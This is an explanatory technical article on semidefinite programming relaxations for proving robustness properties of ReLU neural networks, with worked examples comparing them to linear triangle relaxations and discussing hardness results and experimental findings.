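# Semidefinite programming relaxations for neural network verification

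## What is being proved, and the optimisation tools it needs

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot provide the proof. Semidefinite programming relaxations are one family of methods for the task. They replace the exact problem, which is non-convex and hard to solve, with a convex problem over matrices. The relaxation may fail to verify a network that meets the requirement, but it never verifies one that doesn't. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced the form that applies to networks of any depth, and later work builds on it.

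Much of the interest in verification comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier misclassify them. Defences tested only against known attacks have often failed. Raghunathan and colleagues note that attacks from one paper broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. A proof rules out every attack within a stated limit, including those nobody has thought of. Verification also covers properties unrelated to attackers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

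### The network, the margin and the verification problem

A feed-forward ReLU network computes its output in layers. Write $x^0$ for the input, a vector of numbers such as pixel intensities. Each hidden layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants and replaces negative results by zero:

$$x^k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^k x^{k-1} + b^k), \quad k = 1,\dots,L, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(a) = \max(0,a).$$

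Training fixes the weight matrices $W^k$ and the bias vectors $b^k$. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. The output layer has no ReLU. Its output $f(x^0) = W^{L+1}x^L + b^{L+1}$ contains one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

Suppose the correct class is $i$. Its margin over another class $j$ is $f(x^0)_i - f(x^0)_j$, a linear function $c^\top x^L + c_0$ of the last hidden layer, where $c$ is the difference between two rows of $W^{L+1}$. The verification problem asks for the smallest margin over an input set $\mathcal{X}$:

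$$\gamma^\star = \min\; c^\top x^L + c_0 \quad \text{subject to the layer equations and } x^0 \in \mathcal{X}.$$

If $\gamma^\star > 0$, class $i$ scores higher than class $j$ on every input in $\mathcal{X}$. A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations per image. Some authors maximise the wrong score minus the right one and look for a negative optimum, which is the same problem with the signs flipped.

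The input set is normally a ball around a given input $\bar x$. In the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\rho$, every coordinate may change by up to $\rho$. In the ℓ2 ball, the Euclidean distance from $\bar x$ is at most $\rho$, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Linear functions are easy to minimise over either ball, so all the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. The minimum of $c^\top x$ is $c^\top\bar x - \rho\lVert c\rVert_1$ over the ℓ∞ ball and $c^\top\bar x - \rho\lVert c\rVert_2$ over the ℓ2 ball, where $\lVert c\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $c$ and $\lVert c\rVert_2$ is its Euclidean length.

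A two-neuron network from Raghunathan and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. It has inputs $x_1, x_2$ and hidden values

$$z_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2),$$

and its output is $z_1 + z_2$. Let both inputs range over $[-1,1]$, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. Depending on which neurons are active, the output equals $0$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ or $2x_1$, so it never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 at the input $(1,0)$. The statement "the output stays below 2.5" is therefore true. Whether a given method can prove it is another matter.

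### Why the exact answer is expensive

Without the ReLUs, the problem would be a linear program (*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)*, 2026), and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. With the ReLUs, one can still fix which neurons are active and solve one linear program for each pattern, but Katz and colleagues note that $n$ neurons give up to $2^n$ patterns.

A graph problem shows that this blow-up is no accident of the method. MAX-CUT asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible running between them, and it is NP-hard: no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most researchers expect that none exists. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes it as a network with two ReLUs per edge:

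$$g(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i)\big) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E}|x_i-x_j|, \qquad x \in [0,1]^n.$$

The function $g$ is convex in each coordinate when the others are fixed, so moving a coordinate to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger value, never lowers $g$. Doing this for every coordinate in turn shows that some vector of zeros and ones attains the maximum. Such a vector splits the vertices into two sets, and $g$ counts the edges between them. An exact verifier that was always fast would therefore solve MAX-CUT quickly.

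Katz and colleagues gave the first NP-completeness argument for ReLU networks, but it had gaps. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between, and they replaced it with one that works. They also showed that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that even with one hidden layer and one output, proving an upper limit on the output is coNP-hard (the counterpart of NP-hardness for claims that no bad input exists) over any input set that contains an open set. Both kinds of ball contain an open set, so the problem is hard for either one. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it also stays hard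 for narrow networks, with a single input in $[0,1]$ and layers four neurons wide.

Soltanalian showed that the hard cases do not depend on precisely chosen weights. Under a standard complexity assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network, even after random noise is added to every weight and bias. These hardness results are all worst-case. Soltanalian says explicitly that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and exact solvers do finish on some of them.

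### Relaxations err in one direction

A relaxation enlarges the set of allowed values $(x^0,\dots,x^L)$ to a convex set that is easier to optimise over. The minimum over a larger set can only be lower or equal, so the relaxed optimum $\gamma$ satisfies $\gamma \le \gamma^\star$. If $\gamma > 0$, then $\gamma^\star > 0$, and the bound is a certificate, meaning a proof that no allowed input violates the property. If $\gamma \le 0$, the result is inconclusive, because some input may violate the property or the relaxed minimum may occur at a point that no real input produces. The difference $\gamma^\star - \gamma$ is the relaxation gap, and a relaxation is exact when the gap is zero.

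The standard linear version is the triangle relaxation. Take a neuron $z = \max(0,a)$ and suppose that its input $a$ lies between $s$ and $t$ with $s < 0 < t$. The graph of the ReLU over that range is a bent line, and the smallest convex set containing it is the triangle with corners $(s,0)$, $(0,0)$ and $(t,t)$:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge a, \qquad z \le \frac{t\,(a-s)}{t-s}.$$

Replacing every ReLU in this way gives a linear program. A neuron with $s \ge 0$ passes its input on and one with $t \le 0$ always outputs zero, so only unstable neurons, whose input can take either sign, contribute to the gap. At $a = 0$ the triangle allows $z$ up to $-st/(t-s)$ when the true value is zero, and this excess grows as the interval widens.

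In the two-neuron network, $a$ ranges over $[-2,2]$ for both neurons, so the upper edges are $z_1 \le \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1$ and $z_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1$. Adding them gives $z_1+z_2 \le x_1+2 \le 3$. The linear program attains 3 at the input $(1,0)$ with $z_1=z_2=1.5$, where the real network has $z_1=z_2=1$. The true maximum is 2, so the output does stay below 2.5, but the triangle relaxation cannot prove it.

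Unstable neurons cause similar problems in larger networks. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden neurons. One was trained with an objective based on a linear relaxation. A typical input left about 20% of its neurons unstable, and the linear program failed to certify 22% of test images. The other was trained with a different objective. About 75% of its neurons were unstable, and the linear program failed on 97% of test images.

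The limits $s$ and $t$ are called intermediate bounds, and some method has to supply them before the relaxation can start. Interval arithmetic is the simplest. If the previous layer's values lie between $l$ and $u$, coordinate by coordinate, then

$$s = W_+ l + W_- u + b, \qquad t = W_+ u + W_- l + b,$$

where $W_+$ keeps the positive entries of $W$ and $W_-$ the negative ones. Each sum thus takes its worst case separately. Applying the ReLU to $s$ and $t$ gives the $l$ and $u$ for the next layer. The method costs almost nothing, and it forgets how neurons depend on one another. In the example it gives $z_1 \le 2$ and $z_2 \le 2$, hence an output of at most 4, although $z_1 = 2$ needs $x_2 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2$ needs $x_2 = -1$. The loss can compound with depth, since each layer's intervals inherit the slack of the last.

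Bound propagation is a fast way to get better linear bounds, both for single neurons and for the final margin. It starts from the margin, replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer by a linear function that bounds it in the direction needed for a valid lower bound on the margin, substitutes the layer equation, and repeats until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over the ball has the closed form given earlier. In the two-neuron network, this calculation produced $x_1 + 2 \le 3$. Any line $\alpha a$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU, and α-CROWN, a widely used variant from 2021, tunes these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Most of the computation is multiplication by the weight matrices, which runs well on graphics processors. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*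 (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods scale to networks with millions of neurons. It also points out that they are weak for ℓ2 balls, because a box drawn around an $n$-dimensional ball has a Euclidean radius $\sqrt n$ times as large, so bounds built on coordinate intervals have to hold for many points that the network never reaches.

### Positive semidefinite matrices

Triangles treat each neuron alone. Semidefinite relaxations also keep track of products between pairs of variables, and the rule that keeps those products consistent is positive semidefiniteness. A symmetric $n\times n$ matrix $M$ is positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, if any one of these equivalent conditions holds:

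- $v^\top M v \ge 0$ for every vector $v$;
- every eigenvalue of $M$ is non-negative;
- $M$ is a table of dot products, meaning that there are vectors $u_1,\dots,u_n$ with $M_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j$.

If $M$ is a table of dot products of vectors $u_i$, then $v^\top M v$ is the squared length of $\sum_i v_i u_i$, which cannot be negative. If $v^\top M v$ is never negative, then neither is any eigenvalue, because $v^\top M v$ equals the eigenvalue when $v$ is a unit eigenvector. If the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are non-negative, with orthonormal eigenvectors $q_k$, then the vectors $u_i$ with entries $\sqrt{\lambda_k}\,(q_k)_i$ have the entries of $M$ as their dot products. A 2×2 matrix has these properties exactly when its diagonal entries are non-negative and their product is at least the square of the off-diagonal entry.

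Raghunathan and colleagues reason about the relaxation geometrically. Each network variable becomes a vector, and the product of two variables becomes the dot product of their vectors.

### Semidefinite programs and their duals

A semidefinite program minimises a linear function of a matrix subject to linear equations and the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Write $\langle C, X\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries. The standard form is

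$$\min_X\; \langle C,X\rangle \quad \text{subject to}\quad \langle A_j,X\rangle = d_j \;(j=1,\dots,m),\quad X \succeq 0.$$

If $X$ is diagonal this is an ordinary linear program. Each program has a dual, a maximisation with one number $y_j$ per equation:

$$\max_y\; \sum_j d_j y_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad S = C - \sum_j y_j A_j \succeq 0.$$

Take any $X$ allowed in the first program and any $y$ allowed in the second. Substituting $C = S + \sum_j y_j A_j$ gives

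$$\langle C,X\rangle = \sum_j d_j y_j + \langle S,X\rangle \ge \sum_j d_j y_j .$$

The inequality holds because a positive semidefinite $X$ is a sum of matrices $vv^\top$, and each contributes $v^\top S v \ge 0$. This is weak duality, so every feasible $y$, even a suboptimal one, gives a lower bound on the minimum.

A 2×2 case shows what this is worth to a verifier. Let the matrix have ones on its diagonal and a single unknown $p$ off it, and suppose that the margin to be proved positive is $3.5 + 2p$. The objective is $\langle C,X\rangle = 2p$, and the dual matrix is

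$$S = \begin{pmatrix} -y_1 & 1\\ 1 & -y_2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with the bound } 2p \ge y_1 + y_2 .$$

A solver might begin at $y = (-2,-2)$. There $S$ passes the 2×2 test, and the margin is at least $3.5 - 4 = -0.5$, which doesn't prove the property. A step later it might reach $(-2,-1)$, where $S$ has diagonal entries 2 and 1. Their product exceeds 1, so the point is feasible and the margin is at least $3.5 - 3 = 0.5$. This proves the property, so the solver can stop, although the best dual point, $(-1,-1)$, would give a bound of 1.5. Anyone can check the proof using that one small matrix, without rerunning the solver.

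Stopping early on the original program gives no such proof. A feasible matrix with $p = 0$ has margin 3.5, but other feasible matrices have lower margins, so 3.5 is not a lower bound.

The usual sufficient condition for the best dual bound to equal the true minimum of the semidefinite program is that both the program and its dual are strictly feasible (Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025, *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*). For the original program, this means that some allowed $X$ has only positive eigenvalues. When the condition fails, accurate solvers can become unstable, but a feasible dual point is still a proof.

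### Reading the results

Papers report a verifier's verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. They normally also report an upper bound, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. The attack changes the input step by step in the direction that shrinks the margin, and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. An input on which the attack succeeds is not robust, so no sound method can verify it. The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures.

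On a four-layer MNIST network trained to resist such attacks, at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, Raghunathan and colleagues found that PGD succeeded on 9% of 1,000 test images and that their semidefinite bound left 18% uncertified. The network's robust accuracy on these images was therefore between 82% and 91%, with 9% of the images undecided. A weak attack and a loose relaxation can both leave images undecided, and these figures alone don't show how much each contributes. However, they also found that the margin left after the attack averaged 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones, which suggests that a stronger attack would succeed on some of the undecided images.

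Time per input also matters when comparing verifiers. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, while the linear program took about 5. More recent tables list times in seconds. For a small convolutional MNIST network at ℓ2 radius 0.25, Chiu and colleagues report a PGD upper bound of 98.5% on verified accuracy. α-CROWN verified 0% of the inputs in 2.5 seconds each, and their own strongest method verified 96.5% in 7 seconds each. A verifier can therefore score 0% on a network that is robust on nearly every test input.

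Time limits also affect these figures. Chiu and colleagues stopped every method that searches over cases after 150 seconds per input. On one larger MNIST network, two of those methods show 0% with an average time of exactly 150.00 seconds, which means every input ran out of time. The 0% therefore depends on the time limit as well as on the quality of the bounds.

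## Writing a ReLU network as quadratic constraints and relaxing them

The triangle relaxation needs limits on a neuron's input before it can describe the neuron at all. The semidefinite relaxation starts from a description that needs none. For any real numbers $x$ and $z$, the equation $z = \max(0,x)$ holds exactly when

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge x, \qquad z(z-x) = 0.$$

The equation $z(z-x)=0$ allows only $z=0$ or $z=x$, and the inequalities $z\ge 0$ and $z\ge x$ rule out the smaller one when they differ. Raghunathan and colleagues built their relaxation on this observation, and *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) still uses the same three conditions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) replaces the equation with $z(z-x)\le 0$, which is equivalent because the inequalities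 make both factors non-negative.

All the non-convexity now sits in the product equation. At $x=1$, the values $z=0$ and $z=1$ satisfy it and their midpoint doesn't.

Limits on a variable also have a quadratic form. A number $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when $(x-l)(x-u)\le 0$, which multiplies out to

$$x^2 \le (l+u)\,x - lu.$$

For the interval $[-1,3]$ this becomes $x^2 \le 2x+3$. We use this quadratic inequality instead of the two simpler linear ones because it bounds $x^2$ from above, and the relaxation will treat $x^2$ as a separate variable.

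### The quadratic program for one hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$, and inputs between $l$ and $u$. Write $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The verification problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma^\star = \min_{x,z}\;\; & c^\top z + c_0\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & z \ge 0,\quad z \ge Wx+b,\quad z\odot z = z\odot(Wx+b),\\
& x\odot x \le (l+u)\odot x - l\odot u .
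\end{aligned}$$

This is an exact restatement, so it is as hard to solve as the original problem. The last line describes an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\rho$ around $\bar x$ when $l=\bar x-\rho$ and $u=\bar x+\rho$. An ℓ2 ball needs only one quadratic constraint, $\lVert x-\bar x\rVert_2^2\le\rho^2$, regardless of the number of inputs, and does not have to be enclosed in a box first. Raghunathan and colleagues note that the method accepts any input set that linear and quadratic constraints can describe.

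### The lifted matrix

Every expression in the program is quadratic in $x$ and $z$, and any such expression is linear in the entries of the lifted matrix $P = vv^\top$, where $v = (1, x, z)$. These entries are the products of all pairs of entries of $v$, and because $v$ starts with 1, the first row of $P$ contains the variables themselves. We write $P[z]$ for the part of $P$ that holds $z$, $P[xz^\top]$ for the part that holds the products of inputs with hidden values, and so on.

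In the two-neuron network, $v=(1,x_1,x_2,z_1,z_2)$ and $P$ is a 5×5 matrix with 15 distinct entries. The ReLU equations turn into

$$P[z_1^2] = P[x_1z_1]+P[x_2z_1], \qquad P[z_2^2] = P[x_1z_2]-P[x_2z_2],$$

the input box turns into $P[x_1^2]\le 1$ and $P[x_2^2]\le 1$, and the goal is to maximise $P[z_1]+P[z_2]$. The entries for $x_1x_2$ and $z_1z_2$ appear in none of these constraints.

So far nothing has become easier, because the requirement $P=vv^\top$ is still there. A matrix has this form exactly when it is positive semidefinite, has a 1 in its top left corner and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. The rank condition is the only non-convex one left. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2010), in *Semidefinite Relaxation of Quadratic Optimization Problems*, recommend the obvious move, which is to delete it. The result is a semidefinite program:

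$$\begin{aligned}
\min_P\;\; & c^\top P[z] + c_0\\
\text{subject to}\;\; & P[z]\ge 0,\quad P[z]\ge W P[x]+b,\\
& \mathrm{diag}(P[zz^\top]) = \mathrm{diag}(W P[xz^\top]) + b\odot P[z],\\
& \mathrm{diag}(P[xx^\top]) \le (l+u)\odot P[x]-l\odot u,\\
& P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}$ takes the diagonal of a matrix. Any real run of the network gives a matrix $vv^\top$ that satisfies all these constraints, so the optimum is a valid lower bound on $\gamma^\star$. The technique goes back to Naum Shor's 1987 work on quadratic optimisation, and verification papers call it Shor's relaxation. *Efficient Symbolic Reasoning for Neural-Network Verification* (2023) describes two forms of it that are dual to each other. One replaces every number with a vector, and the other is a Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraints into the objective with multipliers.

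Without $P\succeq 0$, $P[z]$ would have no upper bound, because the other constraints bound it only from below. The condition also ensures that $P[x]$ is a valid input. Each 2×2 principal submatrix of a positive semidefinite matrix is positive semidefinite, so $P[x_j]^2\le P[x_j^2]$. Combined with the interval constraint, this gives $(P[x_j]-l_j)(P[x_j]-u_j)\le 0$. Running the network on $P[x]$ therefore gives an upper bound on $\gamma^\star$ to compare with the relaxation's lower bound.

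Luo and colleagues explain what a matrix of higher rank represents. Every positive semidefinite matrix contains the average products of the entries of some random vector, so the relaxed program imposes the quadratic constraints only on average. For networks, this is easiest to see in the form used by *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020), which puts the variables in a vector $\tilde x$ and their products in a matrix $\tilde X$, and requires $\tilde X \succeq \tilde x\tilde x^\top$. The difference $\tilde X-\tilde x\tilde x^\top$ is a covariance matrix, so a point of the relaxation is a random mixture of network states. A state in the mixture may violate the ReLU equation as long as another state violates it in the opposite direction.

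### Many layers

The extension to $L$ hidden layers repeats the same constraints for each layer. Put all layers into $v=(1,x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L)$ and let $l^k$ and $u^k$ be bounds on the values in layer $k$. With biases, as Ueda and colleagues write it, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_P\;\; & c^\top P[x^L] + c_0\\
\text{subject to, for } k=1,\dots,L:\;\; & P[x^k]\ge 0,\quad P[x^k]\ge W^kP[x^{k-1}]+b^k,\\
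& \mathrm{diag}(P[x^k(x^k)^\top]) = \mathrm{diag}(W^kP[x^{k-1}(x^k)^\top]) + b^k\odot P[x^k],\\
& \mathrm{diag}(P[x^{k-1}(x^{k-1})^\top]) \le (l^{k-1}+u^{k-1})\odot P[x^{k-1}] - l^{k-1}\odot u^{k-1},\\
\text{and}\;\; & P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The 2018 relaxation by Raghunathan and colleagues works for networks with any number of hidden layers, while an earlier semidefinite certificate by the same three authors worked only for networks with one. The relaxation uses a single matrix for the whole network, so the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. The four-layer MNIST network in their experiments has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, which makes a matrix with 1,135 rows and 644,680 distinct entries.

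For $k=1$, the interval constraint describes the input set. For larger $k$, it contains the intermediate bounds, and the program remains valid without them. These bounds are redundant in the exact problem because the network's activations always satisfy them, but they can tighten the relaxation once the rank condition is dropped.

### Variables as vectors

Goemans and Williamson used the vector picture for MAX-CUT in 1995, before it was applied to neural networks. *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* labels each vertex of a graph $+1$ or $-1$, relaxes the labels to unit vectors, solves the resulting semidefinite program, and splits the vertices with a random hyperplane through the origin. The expected cut is at least 0.878 times the best one, so the relaxed optimum exceeds the true one by at most 14%. The proof uses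 non-negative edge weights and unit vectors, neither of which is guaranteed for a general ReLU network.

The same reading works for the lifted matrix, with one vector per row. Call the vector of the constant row $\vec e$. The condition $P[1]=1$ gives it length one. For a single neuron with input $x$ and output $z$, the other two vectors are $\vec x$ and $\vec z$, and the entries translate as follows:

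$$P[x]=\vec e\cdot\vec x,\qquad P[z]=\vec e\cdot\vec z,\qquad P[x^2]=\lVert\vec x\rVert^2,\qquad P[xz]=\vec x\cdot\vec z .$$

The program assigns $x$ the value $P[x]$, the component of $\vec x$ along $\vec e$. The part of $\vec x$ perpendicular to $\vec e$ has squared length $P[x^2]-P[x]^2$, which is the variance of $x$ in the random mixture. If every vector is a scalar multiple of $\vec e$, every variance is zero, $P$ has rank one, and the dot products are ordinary products of numbers.

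The interval constraint places $\vec x$ in a ball with centre $\tfrac12(l+u)\vec e$ and radius $\tfrac12(u-l)$. The ReLU equation becomes $\vec z\cdot(\vec z-\vec x)=0$, so $\vec z$ is perpendicular to $\vec z-\vec x$. By Thales's theorem, the tip of $\vec z$ lies on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to the tip of $\vec x$. In the plane through $\vec e$ and $\vec x$, this sphere is a circle with centre $\tfrac12\vec x$ and radius $\tfrac12\lVert\vec x\rVert$. The linear conditions $\vec e\cdot\vec z\ge 0$ and $\vec e\cdot\vec z\ge\vec e\cdot\vec x$ keep only an arc of the circle in this plane.

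How far can $\vec z$ reach? The centre contributes $\tfrac12\,\vec e\cdot\vec x$, and from there one can go a full radius in the direction of $\vec e$:

$$\vec e\cdot\vec z \;\le\; \tfrac12\big(\vec e\cdot\vec x+\lVert\vec x\rVert\big).$$

When $\vec x$ lies along $\vec e$, its length is $|\vec e\cdot\vec x|$ and the right-hand side equals $\max(0,\vec e\cdot\vec x)$, the true ReLU value. Otherwise, the right-hand side exceeds the true value by half the difference between $\lVert\vec x\rVert$ and $|\vec e\cdot\vec x|$. For a fixed input value, a longer $\vec x$ therefore gives a larger circle and a looser bound. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this using the angle between $\vec x$ and $\vec e$, which widens as $\vec x$ gets longer.

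Zhang's inequality $z(z-x)\le 0$ restricts $\vec z$ to a solid cap of a ball. For one hidden layer, the optimum is the same as with the equation $z(z-x)=0$, because one can lengthen $\vec z$ in a new direction perpendicular to all the other vectors until it reaches the ball's surface, without changing $\vec e\cdot\vec z$. In deeper networks with intermediate bounds, the extra length may violate a bound on $\vec z$, so the equation can give a tighter program.

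### One neuron, worked through

Let $x$ range over $[-1,3]$ and fix its value at $x=1$, where the true output is 1. The triangle relaxation's upper edge is $z\le\tfrac34(x+1)$, so it allows 1.5. In the semidefinite program, the interval constraint gives $\lVert\vec x\rVert^2\le 2\cdot 1+3=5$, and the output can reach

$$\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}\approx 1.618 .$$

This point is feasible, as we can check with the vectors $\vec e=(1,0)$, $\vec x=(1,2)$ and $\vec z=(1.618,\,1)$. Here $\vec z-\vec x=(0.618,\,-1)$, and its dot product with $\vec z$ is $1-1=0$. So the linear relaxation can be tighter for a single neuron.

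The random mixture behind this point has two equally likely states. In one, the input is $-1$ and the output is 0.618. In the other, the input is 3 and the output is 2.618. A ReLU would output 0 and 3. The program only requires $z(z-x)$ to average zero, which it does because the product is $+1$ in the first state and $-1$ in the second. With the correct outputs, the average output would be 1.5, exactly the triangle's value. The triangle consists of the averages of points on the ReLU's graph, so no convex relaxation of one neuron between the same bounds can give a smaller upper bound.

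Repeating the calculation at other inputs gives the whole upper boundary, $z\le\tfrac12\big(x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}\big)$.

| Input $x$ | True output | Largest $z$, triangle | Largest $z$, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.618 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.323 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The boundaries of the two relaxations meet at the ends of the interval, so maximising $z$ alone gives 3 in both. Other objectives can give different bounds. For example, the largest value of $z-\tfrac34x$ over the interval is 0.75. The triangle relaxation gives exactly this bound, but the semidefinite relaxation gives 0.875, attained at $x=0.5$.

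The difference depends on how lopsided the interval is. For $[-1,1]$ the square root is constant, so the curve is a straight line and the two relaxations coincide. For a neuron that never switches, the semidefinite relaxation is looser than the linear one. If $x$ ranges over $[0,2]$, then $z=x$ always and the linear relaxation has no gap, but at $x=1$ the semidefinite program still allows $z=\tfrac12(1+\sqrt2)\approx1.207$. A verifier avoids this by setting $z=x$ for such neurons before solving. Any advantage over the linear relaxation has to come from several neurons at once, whose vectors all depend on the same input vectors.

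### Why intermediate bounds matter

In a deeper network, the vector entering a ReLU is a weighted sum of the previous layer's vectors. If those vectors are long, the circle for the next layer is large, and the slack grows from layer to layer. Intermediate bounds limit the vectors' lengths.

A chain of two neurons shows the size of the effect. Let $x$ range over $[-1,1]$, let $z=\max(0,x)$ and let $y=\max(0,-z)$. Since $z$ is never negative, $y$ is always zero. The program without a bound on $z$ allows $\vec x=\vec z=(0,1)$: the extent of $\vec z$ along $\vec e$ is 0, which satisfies $P[z]\ge 0$, and its length is 1. The output $y$ can then reach $\tfrac12(0+1)=0.5$. In the mixture, $z$ equals $-1$ half of the time, which the program allows because the average is still zero. Adding the bound $0\le z\le 1$ in its quadratic form, $P[z^2]\le P[z]$, excludes this point, because a squared length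 of 1 would need an average of at least 1. The largest possible $y$ falls to 0.125, whereas interval arithmetic alone shows that the second neuron never activates.

Even without intermediate bounds the entries of $P$ stay finite. Ueda and colleagues proved a limit $T_k$ on the sum of the squared lengths in layer $k$:

$$T_0 = \big(\lVert\bar x\rVert_2+\rho\sqrt{n_0}\big)^2,\qquad T_{k} = (1+T_{k-1})\,\big\lVert(b^k\;\;W^k)\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

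where $n_0$ is the number of inputs and the last factor is the sum of the squares of all weights and biases in the layer. In the two-neuron network $T_0=2$ and $T_1=12$, while the real $z_1^2+z_2^2$ never exceeds 4. Each further layer multiplies the limit again, so it says little about a deep network.

Experiments have given conflicting results on how much the bounds help. When Raghunathan and colleagues removed the interval constraints on hidden layers, the program left more than 90% of examples uncertified, too many to be useful in practice. With bounds from plain interval arithmetic it gave good certificates, and they expected tighter bounds to help further. On MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer, Ueda and colleagues found that dropping the bounds barely changed the average optimum compared with a stronger relaxation that keeps them. It also made the programs much easier to solve.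 At 12 layers, their solver finished every instance without the bounds and none with them. They conclude that these constraints were carried over from linear relaxations, which need them, and that there was never a good reason to keep them.

Differences between the two setups could explain much of this. Ueda and colleagues averaged only over instances that every method solved, which leaves out nearly all of the deep networks. They also ran α-CROWN first and deleted every neuron that it showed to be always inactive. That step already uses intermediate bounds, and it would remove the faulty neuron in the chain above. Their networks were also much narrower than the 200-100-50 network of 2018, so the sums that feed each neuron had fewer long vectors. For wide networks the 2018 result is the more relevant evidence, although it is a single remark without a breakdown by network. Neither paper tested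 wide networks with the inactive neurons removed and the bounds dropped.

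## When the semidefinite bound beats the linear one, and when it is exact

For a neuron with one input, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound at least as tight as the semidefinite one. When neurons share inputs, the semidefinite bound can be tighter. The smallest case is the two-neuron network with $z_1=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$, $z_2=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and both inputs in $[-1,1]$. The true maximum of $z_1+z_2$ is 2, and the triangle relaxation gives 3.

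### The two-neuron network by hand

In the vector picture, each input becomes a vector of length at most 1, because the interval constraint for $[-1,1]$ is $\lVert\vec x_j\rVert^2\le 1$. The neurons receive $\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ and $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$. A neuron with input vector $\vec a$ satisfies $\vec e\cdot\vec z\le\tfrac12(\vec e\cdot\vec a+\lVert\vec a\rVert)$, and adding this limit for both neurons gives

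$$\vec e\cdot\vec z_1+\vec e\cdot\vec z_2\;\le\;\vec e\cdot\vec x_1+\tfrac12\big(\lVert\vec x_1+\vec x_2\rVert+\lVert\vec x_1-\vec x_2\rVert\big).$$

The term $\vec e\cdot\vec x_1$ is at most 1. The parallelogram law limits the two lengths together:

$$\lVert\vec x_1+\vec x_2\rVert^2+\lVert\vec x_1-\vec x_2\rVert^2=2\lVert\vec x_1\rVert^2+2\lVert\vec x_2\rVert^2\le 4 .$$

Two numbers whose squares add up to at most 4 have a sum of at most $2\sqrt2$. The output is therefore at most $1+\sqrt2\approx2.414$. This proves that the output stays below 2.5, which the triangle relaxation could not prove.

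The semidefinite program attains this value at $\vec e=\vec x_1=(1,0)$, $\vec x_2=(0,1)$, $\vec z_1=(1.207,\,0.5)$ and $\vec z_2=(1.207,\,-0.5)$, so 2.414 is its exact optimum. For the first neuron, $\vec z_1-\vec x_1-\vec x_2=(0.207,\,-0.5)$, and its dot product with $\vec z_1$ is $0.25-0.25=0$, as the ReLU equation requires. The second neuron's equation holds by symmetry.

The triangle relaxation's bound of 3 requires each neuron to output 1.5. In the vector picture, $\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ and $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$ would then both need length 2. But two vectors of length at most 1 have a sum of length 2 only if they are equal, in which case their difference is zero. The triangle relaxation has no constraint that links the two neurons in this way.

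Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the same effect at a fixed input, $x_1=x_2=\tfrac12$. There the triangle relaxation allows any $z_1$ between 1 and 1.5 together with any $z_2$ between 0 and 1. In the semidefinite relaxation, $z_1$ can reach 1.5 only if $z_2=0$. The largest value of $z_1+z_2$ is $\tfrac12+\sqrt2\approx1.914$ in the semidefinite relaxation, 2.5 in the triangle relaxation, and 1 in the real network.

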